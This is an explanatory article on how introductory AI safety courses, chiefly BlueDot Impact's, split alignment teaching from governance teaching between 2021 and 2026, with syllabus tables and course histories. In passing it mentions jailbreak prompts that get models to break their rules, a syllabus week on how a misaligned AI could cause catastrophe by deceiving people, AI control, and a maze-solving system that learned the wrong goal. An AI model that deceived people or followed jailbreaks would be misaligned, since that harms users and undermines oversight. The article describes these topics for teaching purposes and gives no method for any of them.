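# How introductory AI safety courses divided alignment from governance

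## What are these courses, and in what ways can they divide their subject?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, above all from systems more capable than present ones. Since 2021, newcomers have mostly met the field through short introductory courses outside the ordinary university curriculum. The courses are free, and small groups meet weekly for one to three months to discuss set readings. This format comes from a course that began in Cambridge in 2021 and has been run since 2022 by BlueDot Impact, a London-based nonprofit. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation directed by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, also runs courses, as do student groups at Harvard, Oxford, MIT and other universities.

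AI safety is partly engineering, which covers how to build an AI system that does what people want, and partly law and politics, which cover who may build such systems and under what rules. This is awkward for all these organisers, because a programmer and a lawyer may both want to learn about the subject, and it is far from obvious that they should read the same things.

### The usual format

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is a fairly typical introductory course. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose and much disputed term for AI that could match people at most intellectual work.) Each week for five weeks, a participant spends three hours reading and writing, then joins about eight others for a two-hour video call. A facilitator leads the discussion in each group, called a cohort. Participants can also complete the course in five days.

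Student groups adapt this to campus life by running reading groups, which they often call fellowships. The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard (AISST) runs the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, in which each cohort meets for two hours over lunch or dinner. The facilitators are graduate students and older undergraduates with some research experience. In past semesters, over a hundred people applied and about half got in. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) involves no work outside the weekly meeting.

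Some courses end with a project phase, a few weeks in which participants produce their own work, such as a short piece of research. BlueDot Impact now separates the project from the readings. People who finish its *Technical AI Safety* course can apply for a "sprint", in which they work on a technical project with an expert.

The courses are free, and a few have paid their participants. In autumn 2022 the Center for AI Safety gave $1,000 to each person who completed its course and could legally work in the United States. The usual reward is a certificate, which Edson, in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, offered to political scientists who completed the Center's course in the winter of 2025–26. Academic credit is rare, but a limited number of students in UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group on what goes on inside neural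 networks, can earn two units for attendance and a group project. Harvard's first AI safety course, by contrast, was a regular university course. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, it had about 70 students, a professor, four teaching assistants, a three-hour class each week and a final paper of five to ten pages.

Much of the resemblance between the free courses comes from copying, which BlueDot encourages. In its guidance for local organisers, BlueDot Impact (2026) lets any group immediately use its reading lists, exercises and discussion plans, provided the group credits the source and does not present the course as BlueDot's.

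### Alignment and governance

In *What is AI alignment*, BlueDot Impact defines alignment as making AI systems try to do what their creators intend. In one of its examples, developers train a system to solve mazes and correctly reward it for reaching the exit. But every training maze has its exit in the bottom right corner, so the system learns to head for that corner and gets stuck when the exit is somewhere else. A typical alignment question is how the developers could have found out, before putting the system to use, whether it had learned to seek the exit or the corner.

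Governance concerns the people and institutions around the system. BlueDot Impact describes it as deterring the harmful development or use of AI, which is rather narrow. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) describes it as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. In the courses, it amounts to the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that steer how AI is built and used. One question in the unit outline on *The Proposal Landscape*, a page of BlueDot's governance course, is when, if ever, someone should slow the development of the most advanced models, and who that should be.

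BlueDot describes alignment as providing the tools for steering AI, moral philosophy as deciding where to steer it, and governance as making sure people steer it there. BlueDot admits that the division is not this clean. For example, a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, is a failure of alignment because the model does not behave as its makers intended, and also a failure of governance because nothing deterred the user.

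Organisers commonly use "alignment" loosely to mean the whole technical side of the field, including interpretability and "control", the attempt to keep a system from doing damage even if its goals are wrong.

### A subject on the border

Testing models for dangerous capabilities shows how hard it is to separate alignment from governance. Researchers give a model tasks that could do serious harm outside a test, such as exploiting a software flaw it has found or persuading people of something false. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) wanted developers to measure both whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it was inclined to. Building such tests takes skill in machine learning, but the results were meant to inform decisions about whether to train a model, whether and how to release it, what to tell outsiders and how tightly to secure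 it.

In their scheme, a developer tests weaker models before a large training run and tests the new model at intervals during the run. If the results look bad, the developer can delay or pause the run, find out what went wrong, change the training method, or settle for a smaller model. Under a mature system of regulation, an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve a risky run before it goes ahead. It is hard to say at which step this stops being an engineering problem and becomes a governance problem.

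Reuel and colleagues call this kind of work "technical AI governance", meaning technical analysis and tools that support AI governance. They distinguish it from alignment by its aim. Their definition excludes work that tries directly to make a system safer, but includes a reliable test that helps a regulator decide whether to intervene. This criterion is sensible for sorting research but less helpful for writing a syllabus, since the same test may serve both an engineer looking for a fault and an official deciding what to permit.

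Teachers have put evaluations under both alignment and governance. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk from the perspective of an AI company, Phuong (2024) introduced them as work that technical researchers can do to help policy go well. A governance course at the Harvard Kennedy School, a school of public policy, treats them as instruments of governance in their own right.

BlueDot teaches evaluations in both its technical and governance courses, so an engineer and a policy analyst who take different courses can both learn what an evaluation is. BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* outlines a technical course with a unit on evaluations, in which participants also study how one of four companies tests its models. The optional readings for that unit, listed in BlueDot Impact's *Detecting danger*, include a piece on whether the companies' biological tests measure the risk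 of weapons development at all. The governance course covers evaluations in its first unit, along with the testing organisation METR and the "system card", in which a company reports on a new model and its test results.

### The four pillars

The Center for AI Safety began from a different map. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, sorted the technical problems into four areas, which became the four pillars of the Center's early teaching:

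- **Robustness** is the ability of a model to withstand attackers, unusual situations and rare shocks.
- **Monitoring** covers detecting misuse, knowing when to trust a model's output, and discovering what a model can unexpectedly do.
- **Alignment** means building models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and pursue them safely.
- **Systemic safety** means using machine learning to reduce hazards in a model's surroundings, such as cyberattacks.

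Alignment is only one pillar here, so the word covers much less than when it names the whole technical side. Tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, come under monitoring.

Systemic safety is the closest of the four areas to governance, though not very close. Hendrycks and colleagues gave two main examples: software that repairs insecure code or detects intrusions, and forecasting tools that might help institutions make better decisions, including decisions about AI. They considered policy and governance work integral to safe deployment but placed it "beyond technical work", and they kept to technical research because they expected most of their readers to be machine learning researchers. They said that auditing tools for regulators might one day belong to systemic safety, and such tools are close to what Reuel and colleagues later called technical AI governance. Still, a student could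 do useful research in all four areas without studying laws or treaties.

### Three arrangements

An organiser who wants to offer both alignment and governance can keep them apart, put them together, or start together and divide later.

Separate tracks are two courses, or two sets of cohorts, each with its own readings. AISST tells applicants to its technical fellowship that the program does not cover the governance implications of the problems it discusses, and refers people who want those to its *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*. Students may take both. The tracks still overlap somewhat. *Summer AI safety intro fellowships in Boston and online*, AISST's announcement for 2025, lists threats from misalignment among the policy fellowship's topics, along with audits of AI systems.

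A combined course teaches every participant both subjects on one syllabus. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a 2024 textbook and course, starts with the risks of AI and how present systems work. It then covers the technical problems of making a single system safe, followed by safety engineering, ethics and game theory, and finishes with corporate, national and international governance. A combined course may give the two subjects unequal time. MIT AI Alignment's reading group, for example, has eight weekly units, and only one is about governance.

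In a shared start, everyone takes the same first part or first course and then chooses a technical or a governance continuation. The *AI Safety Fellowship HT25*, from the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), did this within a single term, with a common part on the strategic questions that advanced AI raises. BlueDot Impact does it across separate courses, with *AGI Strategy* as the common first course. But BlueDot recommends and does not require *AGI Strategy* for people heading to its technical course, and its *Frontier AI Governance* requires no earlier course at all. For anyone who skips *AGI Strategy*, the technical and governance courses are in effect separate tracks.

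| Arrangement | Example | Length | Background expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tracks | AISST, Harvard, spring 2026 | 8 weeks for the technical fellowship; a policy fellowship alongside | Basic machine learning for the technical fellowship; none in particular for policy |
| Combined course | Center for AI Safety, online, 2024 | 9 weeks of discussion, then a 4-week project | No technical background |
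| Shared start | OAISI, Oxford, early 2025 | 3 weeks together, then 3 in a technical or governance cohort | A technical or policy background, or a concern about extreme risks |

### Broadening and splitting

Organisers can *broaden* a course by adding societal risks, ethics or governance to what it covers, or *split* it by sending participants to different cohorts with different readings. Either change can happen without the other, but people confuse them because adding a full governance track to a technical course does both at once.

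The student group at Groningen, AISIG, broadened its course without splitting it into separate tracks. Over two years it had taught AI Safety Fundamentals, the course family that began in Cambridge, to more than 40 students. For 2024–25 it switched to the Center for AI Safety's combined course because of its "broader scope", which extended beyond control and misalignment to malicious use, accidents and people's growing dependence on AI.

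In *Announcing an empirical AI safety program*, the Center for AI Safety divided its autumn 2022 technical course by prior knowledge, with an introductory track for newcomers and an advanced track for people who already knew the arguments about existential risk. Both tracks belonged to a course on the four pillars, and neither was a governance track. An organiser could also separate governance from alignment without adding any material, by running the governance weeks of an existing syllabus as a short course.

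The distinction matters when judging whether a change succeeded. Suppose a technical course adds a governance track and applications double. Lawyers and civil servants may have applied because the course finally had readings for them, in which case a broader single course might have attracted them just as well. Or engineers may have applied because they no longer had to spend a week on regulation, in which case the split caused the increase. The doubling is consistent with both explanations, and also with a third, that interest in AI rose that year and any course would have grown.

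Praise from participants has the same weakness. If the Groningen students had preferred the new course to the old one, that would have supported the wider content, but it would not have shown whether they wanted to study it in one group or two. If the technical fellows at Harvard were satisfied, that would show that a narrow course suits people who applied for one, but not that they would have resented a few weeks on policy, much less how the policy fellows would have responded to a few weeks on neural networks.

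A fair test of combined against separate courses would teach the same material to similar applicants, some in one mixed course and some in two tracks. Organisers seldom have a reason to keep those other factors constant. The Center's technical course required a solid background in deep learning, while its combined course required no technical background, so the two differed in audience as well as syllabus. Either could explain a difference in how well the courses did.

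## How did one week on governance become a separate course?

The split between alignment and governance began in Cambridge in the summer of 2021, about a year before BlueDot Impact existed. The organisers had written a technical course to repair a struggling reading group. Some participants were more interested in governance, so the organisers found them three weeks of other readings. By the end of November, those three weeks had become an eight-week course.

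### A reading group that newcomers left

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. It was never clear whether members needed to know any machine learning. Plenty of people turned up, could not follow the conversation and did not come back. The regulars kept having to explain the same basic ideas to newcomers, and many of them had large gaps in their own knowledge.

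Newcomers could not easily prepare at home either. The usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their ideas, or to talk to a researcher. The forum's posts were in no useful order, and beginners could hardly tell the important ones from the half-baked ones. Conversations took up researchers' time, and people who were afraid of asking a foolish question never approached a researcher.

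In November 2020 Dewi Erwan, of EA Cambridge, discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at the university. (EA Cambridge was a local group in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Ngo offered to put together a structured set of readings, originally meant only to prepare people to join the reading group. He later recalled thinking about what would have been most useful to his younger self. He had been a research engineer on DeepMind's AGI safety team, according to BlueDot Impact, so it is not very surprising that the course was technical.

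Ngo mostly selected and arranged existing papers and posts. The founder of RAISE, an earlier and unsuccessful attempt at an AI safety course, thought this was why the Cambridge course worked, since RAISE had tried to write its own material. Using existing material also made the course easy to adapt. A version on another subject needed a reading list and people who knew enough to lead the discussions.

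The first round ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world took the course in two cohorts of five, one led by Ngo and the other by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The organisers wanted to try out the readings and train the ten to lead their own cohorts.

### The 2021 syllabus

Ngo revised the course, which the organisers called AGI Safety Fundamentals, after each round. This is the outline Ngo published in October 2021, after two rounds:

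| Week | Topic | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Introduction to machine learning | Neural networks, how training adjusts them, and learning from rewards |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | What the term means, and when there might be enough computing power to build it |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Why a trained system might pursue goals that its makers did not want |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | How such a system could cause a catastrophe, including by deceiving people |
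| 4 | Learning from humans | Training a system on human demonstrations and human feedback |
| 5 | Decomposing tasks for outer alignment | Splitting hard tasks into parts that people can check, and having AI systems debate each other |
| 6 | Other paradigms for safety work | Interpretability, and mathematical theories of how an AI relates to its surroundings |
| 7 | AI governance | An overview of the field |
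| 8 (four weeks later) | Projects | Participants present their own work |

Ngo described the first half of the course as the case for worrying about AGI and the second half as proposals for technical solutions, which is a fair description of every week except the seventh.

Week 7 had four core readings, which together took about two hours:

- *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, by Allan Dafoe, surveys the field and presents governance work largely as the building of a field.
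- *Cooperation, Conflict and Transformative AI*, by Jesse Clifton, treats governance as an attempt to prevent failures of cooperation. Participants read the first two sections.
- *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, by Luke Muehlhauser, picks out some useful work that people had already done.
- *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing technologies at random, when some of them may turn out to be catastrophic. Bostrom's paper took up nearly half of the reading time.

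These four readings cover why governance might matter and what kind of activity it is. A participant who finished them would have had a reason to care about the subject but learned little about any particular law or regulator.

Governance seems to have been the last topic from early on. The undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which another group adapted from what looks like an earlier version of the Cambridge syllabus, ends with a week on "AGI safety in context". Its required readings are a piece on accidents, misuse and the structural risks of AI, and 14 pages on politics from a research agenda for AI governance. Cambridge participants apparently read that agenda too, because one complained after the summer round that it repeated intuitions and open questions without conveying much knowledge.

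### Three replacement weeks

Applications for the second round opened in late May 2021. The pandemic had moved the course online, so people anywhere in the world could apply. Erwan expected about 50 applications but received several times that number, possibly in part because of lockdowns. The organisers have given the total as 268, 258 and 230 in different accounts. They accepted 168 people, or 63% to 73% of applicants, depending on the total.

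The organisers reported "some demand" for a governance track and responded with a short governance curriculum, which replaced the last three weeks of the course for the governance cohorts. Everyone still read the same material for the first four weeks, so the governance participants studied what AGI is and why its goals might go wrong before they turned to institutions.

The organisers did not say how many people had asked for governance, and none of the three application totals counts them separately, but the number of facilitators allows a rough estimate. There were 28, of whom five led two cohorts each, so there were 33 cohorts of about five people. Only three of the 28 specialised in policy or governance. If nobody else led a governance cohort, there were at most six such cohorts, with perhaps 30 participants in total. Governance was a minority interest on the course, but the organisers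 had advertised the course as being about AGI safety, so this is little evidence of how many people would have applied to a course about governance.

The organisers had already ranked all the participants by their knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage, and had grouped people of similar rank together. They thought people learned better alongside others with a similar background. One of the founders of BlueDot later concluded from the old reading group that a course should choose its audience, and that its organisers should offer something else to the people it leaves out. The founder was mainly thinking of beginners and experts, but the argument applies just as well to engineers and policy analysts.

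There is no sign that the organisers considered the other obvious response, giving everyone more governance. That would have meant either a longer course or fewer technical weeks for the large majority who had come for them. Replacing three weeks for a few cohorts was a much smaller change.

### From three weeks to eight

In October 2021 the organisers invited applications for a third round, to run from January to March 2022. Their plan for governance was still modest. They wrote on the application form that they were "hoping to have" a governance track, in which participants would spend some weeks on governance instead of technical work, and applicants could state a preference. When somebody asked what the track would cover, the answer was a rough reading list that would replace weeks 5 to 7. Participants in the track would have had three weeks on governance instead of one, and would have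 missed the week on splitting up tasks and the week on interpretability.

The plan changed within about six weeks. On 29 November the organisers released a full governance curriculum they had developed with governance researchers and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The announcement, *AI Governance Course*, described eight weeks of readings, group discussions and talks, followed by a four-week project. Participants would spend two to four hours a week on it.

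It gave a reason much like the one for the original course. Many people were interested in governing transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. But they had no introduction that was both broad and deep, could take many people, held them to a schedule and told them about careers. The author admitted that the evidence for this was anecdotal. Still, Erwan and Ngo had found the same problem in alignment a year earlier, and the organisers now had a format that seemed to solve it.

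The alignment track was for people with a background in mathematics or computer science who were considering technical safety research. The governance track was for people considering a career in policy or governance, and the organisers expected it to be accessible to people from a wider range of academic backgrounds.

The organisers expected to run short of facilitators with the right expertise, and they offered to pay them £800 each. A governance track needed facilitators who knew the subject, and there had been only three in the summer. So finding people to lead the discussions was a harder part of adding a second track than compiling the readings.

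### Governance in the alignment course

Once governance had its own course, the alignment course covered it less. By late 2022 Ngo had reduced it to one of three topics in week 7, alongside careers in alignment and "agent foundations", which is mathematical work on what it means for an AI to reason and act within the world. The pieces by Dafoe and Clifton were still required, but Muehlhauser's had become optional and Bostrom's was no longer in that week. The required reading on governance fell from about two hours to 50 minutes.

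Ngo acknowledged that the remaining readings dealt with strategy and building the field, and did not cover how to develop, advocate or carry out specific policies. He referred anyone who wanted to evaluate individual policies to "the parallel AI governance track". Some of the discussion questions still connected the two subjects, including how technical work could make governance easier or harder, and when people with a technical background should consider going into policy.

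The early 2023 version gave governance a whole week again, but made it optional. Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, recorded that week 7 was on governance by default, with about 80 minutes of material, but that a cohort could choose agent foundations instead. Reynolds, who had taken the course in 2021 and was now leading a cohort, preferred governance, but the cohort chose agent foundations. One small group's choice doesn't show what most participants wanted, but by 2023 a person could finish the alignment course without a week on governance.

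### BlueDot and the separate application rounds

The people who had run the course founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 as an offshoot of EA Cambridge. In its founding announcement, BlueDot said that a new organisation would let the team, which had also been running a course on alternative proteins, focus solely on courses. The announcement did not give the division between alignment and governance as a reason, and the two tracks had already run by then. BlueDot kept the two tracks and separated them further.

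In the third round, people had applied for both tracks at the same time, but in 2023 each course had its own call for applicants, deadline and dates. BlueDot Impact set a deadline of 5 January for an alignment course that would run from February to April, and said that a governance course would follow with "a different distribution of target participants". The governance course it advertised that summer had a deadline of 25 June and ran from July to September.

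| | Alignment course | Governance course |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2023 | February to April | July to September |
| Length | 8 weeks, then a 4-week project | 8 weeks, then a 4-week project |
| Weekly time | About 4 hours | About 5 hours, including a session with an expert |
| Main audience | Software engineers and students of technical subjects | People with policy experience, technical people who want to work on governance, and students or people early in their careers |
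| Basis for grouping | Machine learning experience and knowledge of AI safety | Policy expertise |

The two courses had almost the same format, and each was open to the other's audience. BlueDot expected between a quarter and a half of the people on the alignment course, and at least a quarter of those on the governance course, to come from outside the course's main audience. The governance course also explicitly invited engineers. But a person who wanted to study both subjects now had to apply twice and spend about six months of evenings on them, whereas in summer 2021 a governance participant had covered some of each in seven weeks.

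In June 2023 BlueDot also changed the name on its website from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals. In October the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023), which supports effective altruism groups, also listed the alignment and governance curricula separately on a resource page. It recommended the governance curriculum as efficient preparation for research or policy work.

By then the governance course was much more specific than the old week 7. Reynolds's *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* listed a week on "closing regulatory gaps through non-proliferation", with readings on how governments could use the supply of AI chips to control who builds powerful systems, and on how countries compete for technical talent. Another set of readings covered safety standards and the regulation of the most advanced models, and included Shevlane and colleagues' paper on evaluations.

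## How did BlueDot develop the two tracks and then add a shared start?

By 2023 BlueDot taught alignment and governance in separate courses. Many participants in both were new to AI safety, so each course had to begin by explaining how AI systems work and why they might become dangerous. It took BlueDot two attempts to move much of this explanation into a shared first course.

### The syllabuses of 2023 and 2024

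The outlines in this table come from BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, *AI Governance (2023)* and *AI Governance (2024)*, and from its page listing the units of the 2024 alignment course.

| Unit | Alignment, 2023 | Governance, 2023 | Alignment, 2024 | Governance, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Introduction to machine learning | – | – | – |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Introduction to machine learning | AI and the years ahead | How AI systems work |
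| 2 | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence | Potential catastrophic risks | What is AI alignment? | The promise and perils of AI |
| 3 | Goal misgeneralisation | Challenges in achieving AI safety | Learning from human (or AI) feedback | Foundations of AI governance |
| 4 | Task decomposition for scalable oversight | Standards and regulations | Scalable oversight | The AI policy toolkit |
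| 5 | Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight | Non-proliferation | Robustness, unlearning and control | How AI is governed today |
| 6 | Interpretability | International agreements | Mechanistic interpretability | Governance at frontier AI companies |
| 7 | Governance | Additional proposals | Technical governance approaches | Proposals to govern AI |
| 8 | Agent foundations | Career advice | Contributing to AI safety | Contributing to AI governance |
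| 9 onwards | Careers and projects | Projects | Projects | Projects |

Among the alignment titles, reward misspecification means rewarding a system for the wrong thing. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would find some of the same steps useful, such as acquiring resources. Goal misgeneralisation is what happened to the maze-solving system that learned to head for the corner. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check unaided.

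The two 2023 courses overlapped most at the beginning. *Foundational concepts to understand AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2023) pointed out that both used the same video on how ChatGPT works in their first session. The governance course then spent two more weeks on the risks. Its readings included a piece on systems that follow their instructions literally but miss the intent, and another on why measuring an AI system's safety is hard.

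Students in the governance course read more about the technical problem than students in the alignment course read about policy. By the reading times that Reynolds recorded, the first three weeks of the governance course took 260 minutes, over a third of the course's total. The alignment course included 94 minutes on governance, about 12% of the reading time BlueDot listed.

BlueDot Impact's self-paced *AI Governance Course* sets out the single line of argument that the 2023 governance course followed after its introductory weeks. Standards and regulation could reduce the extreme risks from the most advanced models, but some countries might not regulate. A cautious coalition of countries could try to stay ahead of them by controlling hardware exports, guarding its secrets and attracting skilled immigrants, and then use its lead to reduce the risks. Alternatively, it could bring in more countries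 through treaties, if there were ways to verify compliance without exposing private information. One week covered everything else, including slowing AI down and a "CERN for AI" (a joint international laboratory).

In 2024 BlueDot replaced most of this argument with a survey of the subject. The course now had separate units on the tools available to policymakers, on existing rules and on the companies, which had previously been one topic in the week of additional proposals. Non-proliferation, international agreements and the difficulty of making AI safe no longer had their own weeks, although BlueDot still promised an overview of the alignment problem. The new syllabus was probably more useful to people who needed to know how AI governance worked, and it depended less on accepting one strategy.

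The alignment course also became more practical. BlueDot compressed two weeks on how a system's goals can go wrong into one, and did the same with two weeks on oversight. It gave a week to learning from feedback, the training method it credited with making present systems mostly do what people want. In June 2024 BlueDot added the session on robustness, unlearning and control. (Unlearning is an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training.) It did so because researchers were actively working on these topics, participants had asked about them, and the alignment course had seven taught sessions while most of BlueDot's other courses had eight.

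### Governance stayed and agent foundations went

In early 2023, cohorts on the alignment course chose between governance and agent foundations. When BlueDot next ran the course, in March 2024, it no longer offered that choice. Its *Template Session Plan* for that round has a session on technical governance and none on agent foundations.

BlueDot Impact listed agent foundations among the areas missing from its October 2024 course, explaining that eight part-time weeks could not cover everything. The time limit does not explain why BlueDot left out this area in particular. A likelier reason is that, as BlueDot described them, the course mostly covered experimental research on the neural networks of the day, while agent foundations is largely theoretical and might matter more if future AI were built differently. It would have been hard to introduce to beginners in a week, especially in a course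 that had become so empirical.

The remaining governance session was narrower than the old one. Its guiding question was how to measure and reduce the risks of deploying AI models, which is close to what Reuel and colleagues call technical AI governance. In March 2024 the session also covered AI control. BlueDot moved AI control to the new session in June, partly because it was slightly out of place in the governance session and partly because that session already had more than enough material.

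The first session also introduced participants to governance, through a 45-minute role-play. In the scenario, a secretive company has built an AI that can do many remote jobs and will release it to the public in 24 hours. Only the cohort knows, and they have to decide what to do and who could stop the release. The facilitator then announces that the release has gone ahead and that North Korea has stolen the model and is threatening to use it unless the United States helps it expand its nuclear weapons programme. World leaders ask the cohort for advice. The exercise didn't require participants to align a model, so the course taught more governance than its list of units suggests.

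### Steering people between the courses

BlueDot directed applicants mainly by the work they wanted to do. On the 2024 page for its 12-week *AI Governance Course*, it told technical people who wanted to learn about alignment research that the alignment course would probably suit them much better. It still welcomed engineers who wanted to work on governance.

In AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, a five-day version of the alignment course, BlueDot told government policymakers who wanted to learn about governance proposals to consider the governance course. It also warned that the fast-track was for people interested in alignment research and would not teach ordinary machine learning engineers the common techniques for making systems safer.

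BlueDot also considered dividing people by technical skill. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reviewed the March 2024 round and decided against splitting the alignment course this way. Jones concluded that the level was about right because participants had given few very low ratings, and these came about equally from people who found a reading too easy and people who found it too hard. Two different audiences sharing a course would probably also produce complaints from both sides, so the small number of complaints is the stronger evidence. Members of BlueDot's less technical cohorts did sometimes struggle with the interpretability readings.

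### The first common introduction

In September 2024 BlueDot Impact proposed breaking both courses into modules, though it called this a proposal and not a plan. It was running the courses about every four months, and applicants had to wait for the next round. By its own count, each course had four weeks of icebreakers and introductory AI content, four weeks of core content and five weeks of projects. The introductory content was the easiest part for the two courses to share.

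By that December BlueDot had a shared start of this kind, a free five-day online course called *Intro to Transformative AI*. BlueDot advertised 20 places a round. The course covered the technical basis of transformative AI and its possible benefits and risks. Participants could then take a five-day fast-track in either alignment or governance, each about 15 hours long.

Both fast-tracks required the introduction "or equivalent". AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track* directed people wanting to learn the foundations of transformative AI to the introduction instead. This let BlueDot start the governance readings with governance. BlueDot continued to offer the 12-week course, which still began with how AI systems work.

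BlueDot planned an introduction for 23–27 December 2024, an alignment fast-track for 6–10 January 2025 and a governance fast-track for 13–17 January. Someone could have taken all three in under a month, compared with about six months for the two 2023 courses.

The common introduction dealt only with AI, but the governance fast-track also assumed basic knowledge of policy, and BlueDot advised against it for anyone who was unsure how a bill becomes a law. A lawyer who knew nothing about neural networks could catch up by taking the introduction, but there was no equivalent course for an engineer who knew nothing about legislatures. The arrangement did not last long, as BlueDot scheduled the final round of both fast-tracks for 24 February 2025.

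### The 2025 redesign

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. According to BlueDot Impact, o3's results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot took the results as a sign that progress would not slow down. It reviewed its courses and decided they were not comprehensive enough.

BlueDot based its case for covering more subjects on published work about AI safety strategy and more than 50 interviews with experts. It asked the experts how soon AI might pose major risks, how costly it would be to control, how quickly dangerous abilities would spread, whether AI would favour attackers or defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before they acted. Those who worried most about malicious users tended to propose central government control over training and deployment, while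 those who worried most about concentrated power preferred to decentralise training and make society more resilient.

BlueDot responded with "defence in depth", a principle familiar from nuclear reactors, which have containment vessels as well as backup cooling. If one safeguard fails, another may hold. BlueDot sorted most work on AI safety into five layers:

- **Prevent** rogue, hostile or unsafe actors from building unacceptably dangerous systems, through treaties, domestic regulation and control over computing power.
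- **Detect** what a system can do before it causes harm, through evaluations, audits and interpretability research.
- **Constrain** systems that have dangerous abilities, through alignment, control and defences against jailbreaks.
- **Withstand** attacks and accidents that get through, by strengthening biosecurity, cybersecurity and crisis response.
- **Adapt** to a society with AGI, through economic reform and new forms of governance.

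BlueDot acknowledged that people would disagree fiercely about what counts as dangerous, and thought the useful debate was about how thick each layer should be. A more basic problem is that the principle works best when the layers fail independently, and some of these would tend to fail together. If evaluators miss a dangerous ability, a regulator may see no reason to stop the model, and its developer may see no reason to restrict it.

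The scheme had a clear advantage over dividing teaching into alignment and governance because it gave an obvious place to cybersecurity specialists, economists and emergency planners, whom BlueDot also wanted to train.

In the withstand layer, technical work and governance are each of limited use without the other. If somebody uses AI to develop a dangerous virus, scientists need to have built a system that can spot the outbreak early, and a government needs to have settled who acts on the warning and what powers they have. BlueDot Impact's *Defence in Depth*, a unit of its later strategy course, includes readings on both. The main reading is *d/acc: one year later*, an essay about accelerating defensive technology. The optional readings include one on the US federal government's ability to detect and respond to AI-related emergencies, and another on how society might adapt to advanced AI.

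BlueDot nevertheless did not plan one course for each layer. It planned three levels, and at the middle level it divided people roughly by occupation:

| Level | Planned course | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Starter | Future of AI, 2 hours | Everyone |
| Foundational | AGI Strategy | Leaders and entrepreneurs |
| Foundational | AI Governance | Policymakers |
| Foundational | Defensive Engineering | People who build resilient infrastructure and response systems |
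| Foundational | Technical AI Safety | Machine learning engineers |
| Advanced | To be decided by the specialists BlueDot hired | People working on particular problems |

The redesign broadened what BlueDot taught but kept the split. BlueDot noted that all five layers need governance and that at least two, detect and constrain, need technical AI safety, but policymakers and engineers would still study the layers in different courses. The four foundational courses were supposed to run in parallel. In this plan, *AGI Strategy* was a course for leaders, and everyone would share only a two-hour introduction.

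### How AGI Strategy became the first course

BlueDot Impact later gave *AGI Strategy* a much larger role. By July 2026 it recommended the course as a starting point before other courses and opened it to people of all backgrounds. On the December 2026 course page, BlueDot says that most people start with this course and names three audiences: experts in fields such as policy, security or engineering who want to redirect their skills, people heading for technical or governance roles, and ambitious newcomers. Participants are supposed to finish with a view on whether technical research, governance, biosecurity or starting something new would suit them best.

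The syllabus fits this purpose fairly well. In BlueDot Impact's April 2026 outline, participants first consider what future they want and what drives AI progress. They then examine threats, choosing from concentrated power, a gradual loss of human influence, catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. The fourth unit covers defence in depth. In the fifth, participants plan what to do next, and the unit closes with a page on "deeper-dive courses".

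By then BlueDot had reduced the five layers to three in this course: prevent (listed at 30 minutes), constrain (50 minutes) and withstand (30 minutes). Participants therefore get only a brief look at treaties and alignment techniques before they choose between them. Still, *AGI Strategy* is much more balanced than the shared weeks of summer 2021, which were the first half of a technical course.

The two continuations are longer:

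| Course | Length | Preparation | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 hours, over 5 days or 5 weeks | No particular background | Experts redirecting their skills, people heading for technical or governance roles, newcomers |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 hours, over 6 days or 6 weeks | Basic knowledge of how language models are trained; *AGI Strategy* strongly recommended | Researchers, engineers, people early in their careers |
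| Frontier AI Governance | 40 hours, over 6 days or 6 weeks | Some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks is helpful | Technical people exploring governance, professionals in policy, law and similar fields, people considering their next step |

*Technical AI Safety* no longer has a governance unit. BlueDot Impact's May 2026 outline began with a unit on the technical challenge, followed by units on training safer models, detecting danger, understanding what goes on inside a model and minimising harm, and ended with one on careers. The course now presents policy mainly as a career option. BlueDot Impact tells participants that government institutes and companies' policy teams need people who understand the systems, and the closing unit includes a page on policy fellowships.

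*Frontier AI Governance* has changed correspondingly. The 2023 and 2024 governance courses both began with how AI works, but BlueDot Impact's August 2026 outline has no such unit. One unit covers competition between developers, concentrated power and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would rapidly speed up its own development. Another covers contested questions, such as whether developers should release the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of increasingly capable models for anyone to use. Most of the examples are American, though BlueDot Impact says the course also covers Britain, the European Union, China and international coordination.

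### What came of the plan

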